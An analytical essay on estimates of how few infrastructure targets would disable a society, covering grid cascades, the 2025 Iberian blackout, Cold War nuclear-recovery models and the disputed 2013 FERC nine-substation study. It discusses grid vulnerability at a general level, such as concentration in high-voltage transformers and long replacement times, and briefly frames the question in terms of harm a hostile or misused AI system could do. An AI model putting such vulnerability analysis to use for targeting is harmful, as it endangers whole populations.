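# How few targets would have to be hit to disable a society: the public estimates and the evidence

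## What it means to disable a society, and what an estimate must assume

A modern population depends on electricity, water, food supply, communications and government, which in turn depend on particular buildings, machines and people. Since the Cold War, some officials, engineers and writers on catastrophe have argued that losing a small number of these would stop a whole country from functioning. Others reply that countries have taken far heavier damage and recovered. The dispute is usually about how few targets an attacker would have to hit.

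People estimate how few targets would have to be hit for different reasons. Military planners want to know whether strikes on an enemy's economy can end a war, and civil defence planners want to know what to protect at home. Writers on terrorism want to know whether a small group could do the damage of an army. Writers on AI catastrophe want to know how capable a hostile or misused AI system would have to be to do enormous harm. If a handful of strikes could bring down a country, the system could do that harm with much less ability than the more elaborate scenarios assume.

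In these claims, disabling a society must mean preventing it, for months or longer, from meeting its members' basic needs or governing itself. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from evidence about milder disruption.

### The vocabulary

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly harm a whole population. Legal definitions are looser, and neither the American nor the European one specifies a length of time. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a report for the US Congress, traces the American definition to a 2001 law, which covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The report still lists defining the term among the enduring concerns of policy. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities treats infrastructure as critical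 if an essential service cannot be provided without it.

A node is one facility or junction in a network, such as a substation, a pumping station or a data centre. A cascade is a chain of failures in which the loss of one part overloads or cuts off others. In a power grid this can happen within seconds. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts onto the remaining lines. If this overloads another line, protective equipment disconnects it, and the rest must carry still more. Cascades can also cross from one system to another. Water plants need electricity, and the National Governors Association (2024), which advises US state governments, notes that the electricity sector in turn needs water, transport and telecommunications.

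Grid planners guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one of its N major components. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes this law. Operators keep a list of possible losses and simulate them, and after any one of them the remaining equipment must stay within its safety limits. The regulation classes the loss of a single branch or power source as an "ordinary" contingency and puts simultaneous losses in separate categories, depending on whether they share a cause. Operators study some of these multiple losses too, but the basic rule covers one failure, and nearly all claims about small numbers of targets concern several together.

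If a cascade starts, the grid may split into separate areas, some of which keep their power. Engineers call this islanding. If the whole grid loses power, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid without power from outside. They begin with a few generators that can start unaided, restore power to small areas around them and then connect those areas. Restoration time is the time from the loss of a service to its return for most users.

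Spain and Portugal went through all of this in 2025. At 12:33 on 28 April, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the account by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. By 15:30, Spanish operators had eight black-start islands running, although some of the first attempts had failed, the trade publication Power Peak Digest reports. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. The last customers waited around 17 hours for power, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

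### Three outcomes that people confuse

The Iberian blackout was short, but about as large as short blackouts get. Nearly 60 million people live in Spain and Portugal, and ENTSO-E ranks it as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. Such blackouts cost money and can kill people. But most people and organisations "can and do cope" with brief outages, according to *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

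A long loss of services is a different sort of event, but there is no agreed threshold for it. The National Academies set it at blackouts that last at least several days and extend beyond a single utility's territory or a single state. The National Governors Association finds no single accepted definition and instead lists five traits: a duration of several weeks, a high percentage of customers without power, a wide area, severe physical damage to the grid, and the failure of other critical infrastructure. A five-day blackout across three states would meet only the National Academies' definition. The association considers that even the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast and Hurricane Sandy gave only "glimpses" of a prolonged outage.

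Their paper does describe an event that would qualify, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Pacific Northwest. Oregon estimates that many critical functions in its hardest-hit zones would take at least a year to return. The state also expects the earthquake and tsunami to kill between 1,250 and 10,000 people, but that range doesn't include other deaths in the year that followed.

A long loss of services is distinct from the most serious outcomes, the failure of a state and death on a mass scale. These two outcomes can also occur separately. A government can fall while wells and farms keep most people alive, and famines have killed millions under governments that stayed firmly in control. To support the claim that a year without electricity would kill nine in ten Americans, an argument must show that the power would stay off that long and, separately, that so many people would die as a result.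 Proof that a few failures can black out a country for an afternoon is not enough to establish either point.

### Five assumptions behind any number

Any claim that N targets are enough, such as the claim that nine substations could black out the United States, depends on how its author answers five other questions. Authors often answer some of them without saying so.

An estimate must assume a definition of failure. The European Union lists criteria for its member governments to use in judging how serious a disruption is: how many users rely on the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects are, what share of the market the provider holds, how large an area is affected, and whether alternatives exist. The number of facilities lost is not among them. An analyst who counts any blackout across most of a country as failure will get a smaller N than one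 who requires the blackout to last three months, even if both use the same model of the same grid.

The estimate also depends on the system's condition before the attack. European rules distinguish a normal state from an alert state, in which everything still runs within its limits but operators have found at least one possible loss that their available remedies could not fully handle. A failure that they would absorb on a mild spring night may start a cascade on a day when demand is high and several lines are down for maintenance. An N calculated for the worst hour of the year may not hold at other times.

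An estimate must also assume something about protections, such as automatic switches, reserve generators, and plans for cutting off some customers to save the rest. The Iberian blackout makes it hard to settle on a simple rule for them. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected in quick succession. None of the factors it lists is a destroyed facility, so the count of targets behind a blackout in two countries was zero. Yet outside a small area of south-western France, the rest of the European system had no significant disturbance.

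An estimate must also assume how quickly damage can be repaired. Operators in Spain and Portugal reconnected their grid overnight. When equipment is destroyed, crews have to find, transport and install replacements, perhaps with damaged roads and no working telephones. The National Academies distinguish reliability, which is largely about preventing outages, from resilience, which also includes coping with them, recovering quickly and learning for the next time. The N-1 rule concerns reliability, as does a computer model that follows a cascade only until the lights go out. Even a very good model of this kind may contain no information about restoration time, which the analyst must then get from another source.

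Finally, an estimate must assume something about how people will behave. Essential workers may stay at their posts or go home to look after their families. Neighbours may share what they have or fight over it. Officials may ration fuel sensibly, or find that their plans do not fit the emergency; the National Governors Association warns that many state plans assume electricity will be available after a disaster. Some estimates assume that people stay where they are, use up their supplies and die when these run out. Others assume that people will move, improvise and get help, which also needs to be justified.

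Making the most pessimistic assumption about each of these can produce a very small N. That N describes a worst case, and a reader needs to know how likely the combination is. The definition of failure is a choice, so it has no probability. If each of the other four had an even chance of going badly, and the four were independent, all of them would go badly together one time in sixteen. But they are not independent, because a heat wave strains the grid and exhausts the repair crews in the same week, and a long outage wears down the workers who might have shortened it. The true chance could therefore be well above the product of the separate ones, and few people who make such estimates try to calculate it.

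### Two blackouts of the same size

Analysts sometimes fold the extent and the length of an outage into one figure, the person-day: the number of people without service multiplied by the days they go without. Imagine a blackout that leaves 55 million people without power for two days. It comes to 110 million person-days. Now imagine one that leaves 1 million people without power for 110 days. That also comes to 110 million person-days. (So does an eight-hour blackout across a country of 330 million.)

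The two-day blackout affects far more people, and some of them die, for instance because a medical device at home stops working. Shops throw away food and firms lose two days' trade. But the power comes back before most households run out of food or most hospitals run out of generator fuel.

In the 110-day blackout, those reserves run out within the first weeks. Backup generators built for short use break down. Businesses close for good, patients who need regular treatment have to move, and a large part of the population may leave. But 1 million people are a small part of a large country, and the rest of the country can send crews, food and buses. If the 55 million had stayed without power for as long, far fewer outsiders would have been available to help each of them.

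If an outage of D days does harm h(D) to each person, the total harm to P people is P × h(D). Person-days measure that total correctly only if h(D) grows in proportion to D. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the duration, because reserves run out and each problem makes the next one worse. The two-day blackout then scores 55 × 2² = 220 (in millions) and the long one scores 1 × 110² = 12,100, which is 55 times as much. If people adapt, so that harm grows only with the square root of the duration, the short, wide blackout is worse by a factor of about seven. Both curves are hypothetical. The National Academies say that costs grow with the duration and extent of an outage, which settles the direction of the curve but not its shape, and much of the disagreement over fragile societies is about that shape.

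Records of past outages can have a similar limitation. The National Academies chart 1,002 disturbances on the American high-voltage grid between 1984 and 2015 by the amount of demand that lost supply. Large outages are much more common than the frequency of small ones would suggest, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But the chart shows only size, so a two-hour blackout and a two-month one could appear at the same point.

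A count of targets therefore means little without a duration. Someone who claims that hitting ten nodes would black out the country for a year, rather than a day, must show that the attack would cause a blackout and also explain why repairs would fail for that long.

### The two positions

Those who think a few targets would be enough argue from how modern systems work. Owners have cut spare capacity to save money, a small share of the nodes carries a large share of the load, and some equipment takes a long time to replace. Each service depends on the others, so a failure in one spreads and makes repairs harder. Households and shops hold only days' worth of food, fuel and medicine. On this view an attacker need not destroy much, because if the first attack keeps the power off for longer than the stocks last, hunger, thirst and disorder will cause the rest of the damage.

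The opposing view is based on how people respond to the damage. When a network breaks into separate parts, some of them keep running. Operators restore the most urgent services first and use makeshift arrangements that would normally be rejected. Families move in with relatives, towns share generators, and governments send supplies from undamaged regions. On this view, an attacker who wanted to keep a society disabled for months would have to keep doing damage faster than others could repair it. An estimate would therefore have to count the targets hit each week for as long as repairs continued, and the total would be large.

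## The case that a few targets would be enough

People who think a few strikes would be enough accept that damaged societies repair themselves, but they argue that some losses would slow the repairs so much that the attacker would hardly need to strike again.

The argument starts from concentration. Owners build a few large facilities because one large facility often costs less to run than several small ones. High-voltage transformers, which adjust the voltage so that power can travel long distances, make up less than 3% of all transformers in the American grid but carry 60 to 70% of the electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015). *Nuclear Crash* (1987), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, described a trend towards greater concentration across American industry.

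The services also depend on one another. Every factory needs transport for its materials, workers and products, so an undamaged plant may still stop. Repair crews need fuel, steel and telephones, which may also be unavailable. Some equipment is slow to replace even in normal times. Manufacturers build most high-voltage transformers to order, and in 2010 buyers waited 5 to 16 months for one, or in some cases well over 20. Meanwhile, households and shops keep only small stocks.

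Each of these weaknesses is tolerable alone. Small stocks do little harm if repairs are quick, and slow repairs do little harm if other plants can fill the gap. The danger comes from having them all at once, which seldom happens in ordinary operation. Grid operators prepare for single losses under the N-1 rule and have lived through them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that, as of 2015, no region of the United States had ever lost several high-voltage transformers simultaneously. Nobody has observed the recovery from such a loss either, so a long record of reliable service is weak evidence about whether an attack on several nodes would succeed or fail.

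### A race against the stocks

Cold War economists gave this argument a more exact form. S. G. Winter of the RAND Corporation wrote in 1963 that a damaged economy is in a race to rebuild its capital, and with it its output, before people use up the inventories they live on in the meantime. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the US Congress, describes the same race. A country wins, or becomes "viable", when it produces at least as much as it consumes and wears out. If its inventories run out before then, it becomes poorer each year.

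A simple version of the arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Suppose a country holds S days' worth of some essential good at the normal rate of use. After an attack it can produce only a share p of normal output, and its people consume a share c of what they used to. As long as c is larger than p, the stock lasts

T = S / (c − p) days,

and the country wins if it can restore production within that time. With 30 days of stock, output at 70% of normal and no change in consumption, T is 100 days. If people cut their consumption to 80%, T rises to 300 days, and at 70% the stock never runs out.

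If output instead falls to 20%, the stock lasts about 38 days, and the same cut in consumption extends that only to 50. These numbers are invented, and real output would recover gradually, but they show that rationing helps a great deal after moderate damage and very little when almost all output of an essential good is lost. Anyone who claims that a few strikes would disable a country therefore has to show that output of an essential good would fall very far and stay down for longer than T. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to predict the outcome of the race after a large nuclear war. It thought the outcome would depend as much on how well the survivors organised themselves as on the physical damage.

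### How much destruction is enough?

In the 1960s, the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had to decide how many missiles and bombers would deter a Soviet attack. His test was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack on the United States. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he described the aim as damaging an aggressor until its society was no longer viable.

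The definition of that point kept changing. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* (1963), the budget director, Kermit Gordon, defined it as killing 30% of the Soviet population, or 68 million people, and destroying 150 cities, half of industrial capacity, and the government and its military controls. A year later, McNamara told the President in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (1964) that killing 25% of the population and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be enough. He admitted that the question of how much destruction was needed could not be "answered precisely". Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later gave the criterion as 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book, they called it a "judgment" that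 the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

In a 1963 comment since published by the State Department, a reader inside the government noted that the planners' justification for their missiles had changed over three years of plans, while the proposed total had hardly changed. They first proposed 1,987 missiles to attack Soviet forces, then 2,163 to limit damage to the United States, and then 1,972 for assured destruction. The case for the newest total also relied on six unfavourable assumptions at once. The reader calculated that even if each had an even chance of being true, all six would be true only one time in 64.

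Those unfavourable assumptions were that Soviet forces and defences would be stronger than expected, and American weapons less reliable and easier to destroy. McNamara wanted a number of weapons that would be enough even under those conditions, so the assured-destruction criteria do not give the smallest number that might be enough, which is what a writer on fragile societies wants. His planners also tended to count damage from blast and leave out fire, because fire is hard to predict, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a real all-out attack would probably destroy far more than the official figures implied.

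Estimates by McNamara's analysts offer some support for the point about concentration. They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15% of the Soviet population and destroy 59% of its industry, while 200 would kill 21% and destroy 72%. The first hundred would therefore destroy more than four times as much industry as the second hundred. But these figures cover only the damage from the attack. They don't show what the Soviet Union could have done in the following year with the other 41% of its industry, or how soon it could have rebuilt the rest.

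### Small attacks on one industry

The Office of Technology Assessment tried to describe what would happen to a society after the day of the attack. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had asked it to examine the effects of nuclear war on civilians, economies and societies in both superpowers. According to Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* (1979), the committee had earlier asked the office to check some surprisingly low casualty estimates from the Defense Department, and the office had found some of the assumptions unreasonable.

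The analysts described four cases, from a single explosion to the use of most of an arsenal. They calculated deaths and physical damage, but they had no model of recovery and reasoned in words about how one effect would lead to another. They called the results "sketches" and warned that the findings of a detailed study would mostly reflect its assumptions.

In one case, the Soviet Union fires ten missiles at a single American industry on which much of the economy depends. The analysts calculated that the attack would kill about 5 million people and destroy 64% of the industry's capacity, and they expected it to shatter the economy. Firms far from any explosion would close, contracts and credit would lose their meaning, and the country could return to the conditions of 1929 to 1933, with factories idle and workers unemployed. They also wrote that most workers and equipment would survive unharmed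 and that "economic recovery would eventually take place". The forecast of recovery assumes that no further attacks follow and that the government rations what is left.

The figure of "ten missiles" is ambiguous because each missile carried ten warheads, so the attack would involve ten launches but a hundred explosions. The number of targets depends on which of these one counts.

In another of the four cases, an attack on American nuclear forces rather than on the economy might kill as many as 20 million people, mostly through fallout. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment judged that economic viability "would not be at issue" afterwards, because such an attack would be much less likely to create bottlenecks. By these estimates, it could kill up to four times as many people as the attack on the economy but do less to stop the economy working. If that is right, the amount of destruction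 is a poor guide to whether a society keeps functioning, as people who believe in fragility have always said.

Eight years later Sastry and colleagues went looking for the minimum. They wanted to know the smallest number of nuclear weapons that would collapse the American economy. Each superpower could then cut its arsenal to roughly that level and still deter the other, and the number would also show how nearly perfect a missile defence had to be. (A low answer favoured deep cuts and counted against President Reagan's planned missile shield, and they drew both conclusions.)

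The study used a computer model that the consultancy Pugh-Roberts Associates built for the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1980. The model divides the economy into fourteen sectors, eleven of which produce goods and services, and links them with hundreds of equations. It recalculates everything at each small step forward in time. Low output leaves less to invest, low investment slows rebuilding, and slow rebuilding keeps output low. Supply and demand need not balance, so the simulated economy can stay depressed.

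The MIT researchers made one important change to the equations. In the original version, when an attack destroyed 30% of a broad sector, every customer of that sector received 30% less. The researchers thought this hid the danger of losing one crucial product within the sector. In their version, equipment that could not run without that product stood idle, though undamaged, until new plants or substitutes brought it back into use.

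Their main result is that 1 to 2% of the Soviet arsenal could cause a complete and lasting economic crash. The smallest attack they simulated killed or injured about 10% of the population and directly destroyed about 8% of the economy. Even in the most optimistic runs, output then fell to less than a third of its earlier level, and they thought it very unlikely to regain that level for decades. They stressed that the trends were more reliable than the exact values, and that the results were "suggestive rather than definitive".

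The researchers used "crash" to mean that the national economy would break up into regional ones, with some economic activity continuing in each. They thought this would take two or three hundred weapons, and that the country could probably rebuild after two or three dozen. They are less consistent about hunger. They write in their introduction that most of the country's more than 200 million people might starve within months, but in their conclusion they describe millions of city dwellers starving and millions more leaving for the countryside.

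### Models that could not fail, and one that could

The MIT result contradicted most earlier work. In a 1973 Army-funded model from the Stanford Research Institute, the economy recovered fully within about fifteen years of attacks using between 4 and 20% of the Soviet arsenal. Sastry and colleagues examined how the model produced this recovery. After one simulated attack on a single industry, national output rose from 21.8% of its pre-attack level in the second year to 61.4% in the third, because the modellers had assumed that replacing capital takes two years, so the lost plants came back more or less together. The Stanford modellers openly acknowledged that steady recovery was built into their models and that their figures were upper limits, so the results are not evidence that a real economy would avoid collapse.

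But the MIT team also had to assume some of what they wanted to find out. In the standard run of one of their larger attacks, transport capacity caught up with demand after about a year. When they changed this to two years, the economy barely grew for the next quarter of a century. They had good reasons to think their assumptions understated the harm. For example, they left out the cost of the extra investment in rebuilding transport, as well as fallout and damage from electromagnetic pulses. Still, their most surprising result, that an interruption of a year or so leads to decades of stagnation, depends on the feedbacks in the equations being about right under extreme conditions. The model did reproduce the growth of the American economy over the previous two decades, but those decades contained no comparable shock.

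Public confidence is even harder to estimate. In the model it is the extent to which people believe that work and investment will be rewarded, and when it falls they work less, save less and start to scavenge. The researchers left adverse psychological effects out of their standard runs because they could not predict their size. When they added even modest ones, the economy collapsed after the smallest attacks they considered. Whether the model predicted a long depression or a collapse therefore depended on a quantity that nobody knew how to measure. An earlier study with the same type of model had found a "threshold" of damage beyond which people's reactions prevented recovery, according to *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the emergency agency.

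The MIT team also varied the casualties in the larger attack. When they assumed that half of those hurt survived with injuries, instead of about a fifth, more people were alive but output was lower. The injured needed care in the early years, when the economy was most vulnerable, and by the time they could help the recovery, the damage was lasting.

Hill reviewed about three decades of this literature and distinguished two kinds of national study. Some researchers only counted what would survive, such as people, factories and managers, and inferred from the totals whether recovery was possible. Others simulated the recovery, often with input-output tables, which record how much each industry needs from every other. Both groups mostly found the prospects for recovery favourable. In *Economic Recovery* (1965), the RAND economist Hirshleifer also saw nothing in the historical record to justify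 pessimism about eventual recovery.

Many of the optimists had found bottlenecks too. One team calculated that adding a single weapon to a large attack could create a shortage of printing and publishing capacity, though few people would say that such a shortage had disabled the country. In 1968 another researcher, Pearsall, concluded that an attacker could design strikes on individual sectors that would block recovery. He nevertheless expected survivors to get round the resulting bottlenecks with other suppliers, substitute materials, more manual labour and well-chosen investment. Pearsall and the MIT team agreed that bottlenecks exist but disagreed about how quickly people would get past them.

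Input-output tables cannot settle how hard recovery would be. Hill points out that they usually allow no substitution between sectors, which makes recovery look too hard, and perfect substitution within each sector, which makes it look too easy. They also assume that relations between industries stay as they were in peacetime, and most of the models assume working money, law and property rights. He concluded that nobody had produced a definitive quantitative answer about recovery, and nothing in the MIT report, published the same month as his review, changes that.

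### From missiles to substations

In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment studied the physical vulnerability of the electric power system and concluded that an attacker would need to hit very few targets, and could do so without nuclear weapons. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the office found that destroying two or three transmission substations almost simultaneously would in most cases cause a serious blackout of a region or a utility. The blackout would be short wherever local generation roughly matched local demand. Losing more than three would cause "long-term blackouts in many areas of the country".

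The debate relies on this finding for more than its wording supports. It refers to regions and "many areas", while the claim that nine substations could black out the whole country comes from a federal regulator's 2013 analysis. The quoted passage does not specify how long "long-term" is, and it describes the loss of electricity but not what would happen to the people without it. The Congressional Research Service adds that operators could probably restore limited service fairly soon by rerouting power, using portable transformers and supplying districts in turn, though the weakened network would remain prone to further failures. It found wide agreement that an attack on several transformers could be catastrophic, but called the actual risk "an open question" because little was known about what attackers could do.

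The numbers in the nuclear studies cannot supply the missing steps, because a nuclear weapon destroys much more than one node. In their standard case, Sastry and colleagues assumed that each explosion levelled everything within 3.6 miles, an area of about 40 square miles. An attacker with conventional weapons would have to hit every facility in that area separately, so a hundred warheads might correspond to many more conventional strikes. Nuclear attacks also kill many of the people who would do the repairs. After an attack that destroyed little besides equipment, the engineers would still be alive, and outside help could arrive without crossing burnt and radioactive ground.

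The nuclear results also matter for attacks that involve no radiation, because the MIT team left fallout out of their simulation and the economy still crashed. They describe a mechanism in which the loss of one essential product leaves undamaged equipment idle while stocks run down. Any attack that removed enough of that product for long enough could have the same effect.

Most small attacks would do too little damage to disable a society. The ten missiles of 1979 destroyed about two-thirds of an industry, and the MIT attacks cut the supply of a crucial product to almost nothing. But a handful of ordinary strikes on an industry with many separate plants would remove a much smaller share, and rationing works best when the share lost is small. Electricity is different, because a cascade that starts with a few losses might cut off nearly all of the supply for a time.

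## The claim that nine substations could black out the United States

On 12 March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported the best-known estimate of this kind, that a coordinated attack on nine of the country's 55,000 electric substations could black out the United States from coast to coast. Time's summary, *U.S. Could Be Plunged Into Blackout By Minimal Attacks*, said the blackout could last weeks or even months if summer demand was already straining the grid. The estimate came from unpublished work at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the American high-voltage grid.

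Comparing nine substations with all 55,000 makes the share look too small, because most of the 55,000 matter only locally. Nine is about a sixtieth of 1% of the total, but roughly 1 to 3% of the several hundred large substations that the Congressional Research Service counts on the high-voltage network. That is still a small share, which fits the argument that the grid depends heavily on a few facilities. Judging whether losing them would black out the whole country, and for how long, requires knowing how FERC's staff arrived at the number.

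### Two slide presentations

In February or March 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, told his staff to identify critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. He later told the Energy Department's inspectors that he had wanted to check two older reports, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). In those reports, Congress's auditors in 1981 and the National Academy of Sciences in 2012 had found the federal government badly prepared for long blackouts caused by war, sabotage or terrorism. FERC told the Senate that Wellinghoff had not stated a purpose when he ordered the work.

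Much of what the public knows about how FERC's staff did the study comes from written answers to Lisa Murkowski, the senior Republican on the Senate's energy committee. In the *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, officials said the team chose its method in February or early March and considered no alternatives. The staff presented their first results to Wellinghoff on 20 March, in a meeting of about half an hour. He responded with questions and, according to the Office of Inspector General, also asked for scenarios that would make the national grid collapse. The staff presented their answers on 12 April. FERC's *Attachment Question 1*, a log of the documents behind the Journal's story, lists the slides from those two presentations and a supporting summary from May as the whole study.

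The only participant from outside the agency was a contractor who had advised FERC for about ten years and who oversaw the technical side. He and the two staff engineers who led the work each had decades of experience in the electricity industry, but the team worked quickly and had no outside reviewers. Engineers at the utilities might have questioned the team's assumptions about how their equipment would behave. Wellinghoff presented material from the study to utility chief executives in June, two months after the second set of slides.

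FERC did the study before the attack on the Metcalf substation in California, though newspapers covered both in early 2014. The attack came on 16 April 2013, four days after the second presentation. It knocked out 17 transformers, but operators rerouted power around the site and avoided a local blackout, according to NPR's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says*.

Both sides soon cited the Metcalf attack as evidence. Wellinghoff called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism ever to involve the grid. In *Grid Security*, a speech to the Senate, Murkowski (2014) called such remarks "sensational" and pointed out that many people had not known about the attack until months later, because nobody had lost power. She took this as a sign of the grid's resilience. Two weeks later Mary Landrieu, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee,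 said that the attack had reportedly come very close to shutting down a large part of the western grid (*Electric Grid Reliability* hearing, 2014).

As evidence about the nine substations, Metcalf is weak either way. It shows that operators coped with heavy damage at one site on one occasion. Grid planners prepare for roughly that, since the Congressional Research Service notes that they generally anticipate the loss of a single high-voltage substation. FERC's staff were asking about several substations lost together, far apart, which is a much harder problem for operators. (The Congressional Research Service's remark that no American region had ever lost several high-voltage transformers at once dates from two years after Metcalf, so it presumably refers to losses at separate sites.)

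### Where the eighteen months came from

The most alarming line in the Journal's article, quoted from what the newspaper called a memo, was that the whole American grid would be "down for at least 18 months, probably longer" after the attack described. If that were a result of the modelling, it would be the most important one, because a blackout that long would meet any definition of disabling a society.

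The nine-substation claim wasn't a result of the modelling. FERC's *First Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* identifies the memo as an internal email of 25 June 2013 from Len Tao, the agency's director of external affairs. Tao was a lawyer whose job included shaping the chairman's message, and he wrote the email to help Wellinghoff prepare for a meeting with national security staff at the White House. He based it on his conversations with Wellinghoff and did not see the study until March 2014, when the senators asked for copies. When the Journal asked him about the email, he replied that he had no expertise in grid engineering and no "informed opinion" about the effect of losing particular substations.

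Murkowski had also asked FERC to match nine statements in the article to the documents behind them. FERC's *Attachment Question 2* lists Tao's email, the second set of slides and the May summary for the statement about nine substations, but only the email for the 18-month figure. Tao's sentence also assumed a loss beyond the nine substations, so it described a larger attack than the one in the headline.

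FERC told the senators that the tone of the email reflected Wellinghoff's views at the time. He may have been thinking of the wait for new high-voltage transformers, which can be more than a year. If so, the email gave the time needed to replace the equipment as the length of the blackout. The blackout could be much shorter, because the Congressional Research Service expects makeshift arrangements to restore limited service fairly soon. A region might wait 18 months for its final transformer while most of its people had electricity for at least part of each day. The blackout would last as long as the wait for transformers only if the makeshift arrangements failed too, and Tao did not try to show in the email that they would.

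### What the Energy Department's reviewers found

The best public account of the study's assumptions comes from a dispute over whether it was secret. In April 2014, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2014) warned FERC about its handling of the material, after two experts with the power to classify documents said that some of it might be secret. FERC asked the Energy Department for a formal decision in July, and on 11 August the department ruled that the study was not classified. Both experts agreed after seeing more information from FERC.

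The Office of Inspector General quoted the reviewers' reasons in January 2015. They wrote that the analysis's result depended on assuming that all the power stations concerned were running at full capacity, that every safety system designed to prevent such a collapse failed, and that the substations were completely lost and could not be rebuilt. The reviewers called these assumptions "highly unlikely". Even if all the assumptions held, they wrote, the grid would break up into "islands of power" rather than suffer a "total loss of power".

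The staff had therefore assumed the worst case for the condition of the grid, its protections and repairs. Assuming that every safety system fails at once is far more extreme than assuming peak demand, which occurs every year, though only briefly. Protective systems can fail in combination, as the Iberian blackout of 2025 showed, but even then they kept the disturbance out of nearly all the rest of Europe.

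Assuming that nothing is repaired is reasonable in a study of whether a cascade would start, but a study that assumes this can't also be evidence that the power would stay off for months. The reviewers noted that the islands would last for "an unspecified length of time". On their account, the simulations established neither the "weeks, if not months" of darkness in the Journal's article nor the 18 months in Tao's email.

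The reviewers' objections are a good reason to stop quoting nine as a finding about the real grid, but they did not work out the number under more ordinary assumptions. It might be fifteen substations, or fifty, or there might be no realistic number that would black out the whole country at once.

The review itself also calls for caution, because the reviewers were deciding a legal question, whether releasing the study could be expected to damage national security, and relied partly on what FERC's staff told them. In 2013, when FERC wanted utilities to improve their security, its staff described the effects on the grid as potentially devastating. When FERC officials asked for the ruling in 2014, they called the same scenarios "hypothetical" and said they were based on public documents. Experts at FERC, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security told the inspectors that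 classifying the study would stop the government from sharing it with the industry, so the people who supplied the information had a reason to want the answer they got. The Office of Inspector General concluded that FERC's staff had discredited their own results, "whether intended or not".

A motive of this kind doesn't cast much doubt on the list of assumptions, because what the staff put into their simulations is on record. It matters more for the reviewers' broadest conclusion, that losing the substations would not lead to the outcome in the study or to any other that could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Their objections support the first part of that conclusion much more than the second, since a blackout could be a disaster even if it affected far less than the whole country.

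The phrase "islands of power" can describe very different situations, as two examples with invented percentages show. If the islands contained 80% of a population of 330 million, 66 million people would be without electricity, more than the 55 million affected by the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. If the islands contained only 20%, 264 million would be without it. Neither would be a total loss of power, and it isn't clear from the reviewers' published reasons which case is closer to the truth.

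The review therefore did not end the argument. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2015 that the inspectors' findings appeared to discredit FERC's analysis of the risk, but that most analysts still accept that severe regional outages, "if not national" ones, may be technically possible under certain conditions. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar conclusion in 1990 about losing a handful of substations. Wellinghoff also told the inspectors that his slides had shown that "sections of the grid would black out" if a number of pieces of equipment were destroyed. He and many of his critics seem to agree on this claim, which is much weaker than the claim of a coast-to-coast blackout.

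The number of targets is little help in judging how likely such an attack is, because it doesn't measure how hard it would be to make them all fail together. FERC's study assumed the substations had already failed and examined what would follow. Someone worried about a small group of attackers also needs an estimate of the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service left the actual risk open, but thought the most serious attacks could require operational information about the grid and some sophistication.

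### The argument over publishing the figure

FERC's acting chairwoman, Cheryl LaFleur, condemned the Journal on the day the article appeared. In a statement quoted in Courthouse News' *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*, she accused the newspaper of crossing "the line from transparency to irresponsibility" and giving the country's enemies a roadmap. She acknowledged that it had not named the critical substations. Murkowski objected that the article still gave too much away, because it included numbers and regions. She and Landrieu asked the Inspector General to investigate the leak, and they said they would consider a new law if the leak had not broken an existing one.

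Utility Dive reported that Wellinghoff, who had left FERC by then, answered that the information was not secret. He told the inspectors that it came from public sources and that he had always meant to give it to the industry so that companies could make their substations safer. He denied releasing any specific information but acknowledged discussing the general nature of the weaknesses with at least one journalist.

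Wellinghoff's staff had worried about this from the start. According to FERC, the head of its infrastructure security office advised him in April 2013 to use generic simulations if he wanted to discuss the subject outside the agency, but he declined. A senior official wrote that the analysis would make "a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks". Wellinghoff and the staff later gave the inspectors conflicting accounts of how much concern the staff had expressed to him. The inspectors thought the surviving emails supported the staff, but they found no emails in Wellinghoff's account for the relevant part of October and November 2013 and could not fully settle the matter.

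Even if the individual facts were public and harmless, collecting them could make them sensitive, as the Office of Inspector General pointed out. FERC's staff had collected them, and a list of the most important substations would save an attacker the work of identifying them. The Department of Homeland Security would have treated the analysis as sensitive but unclassified, and it advised FERC to show it only to the utilities concerned and to selected federal offices.

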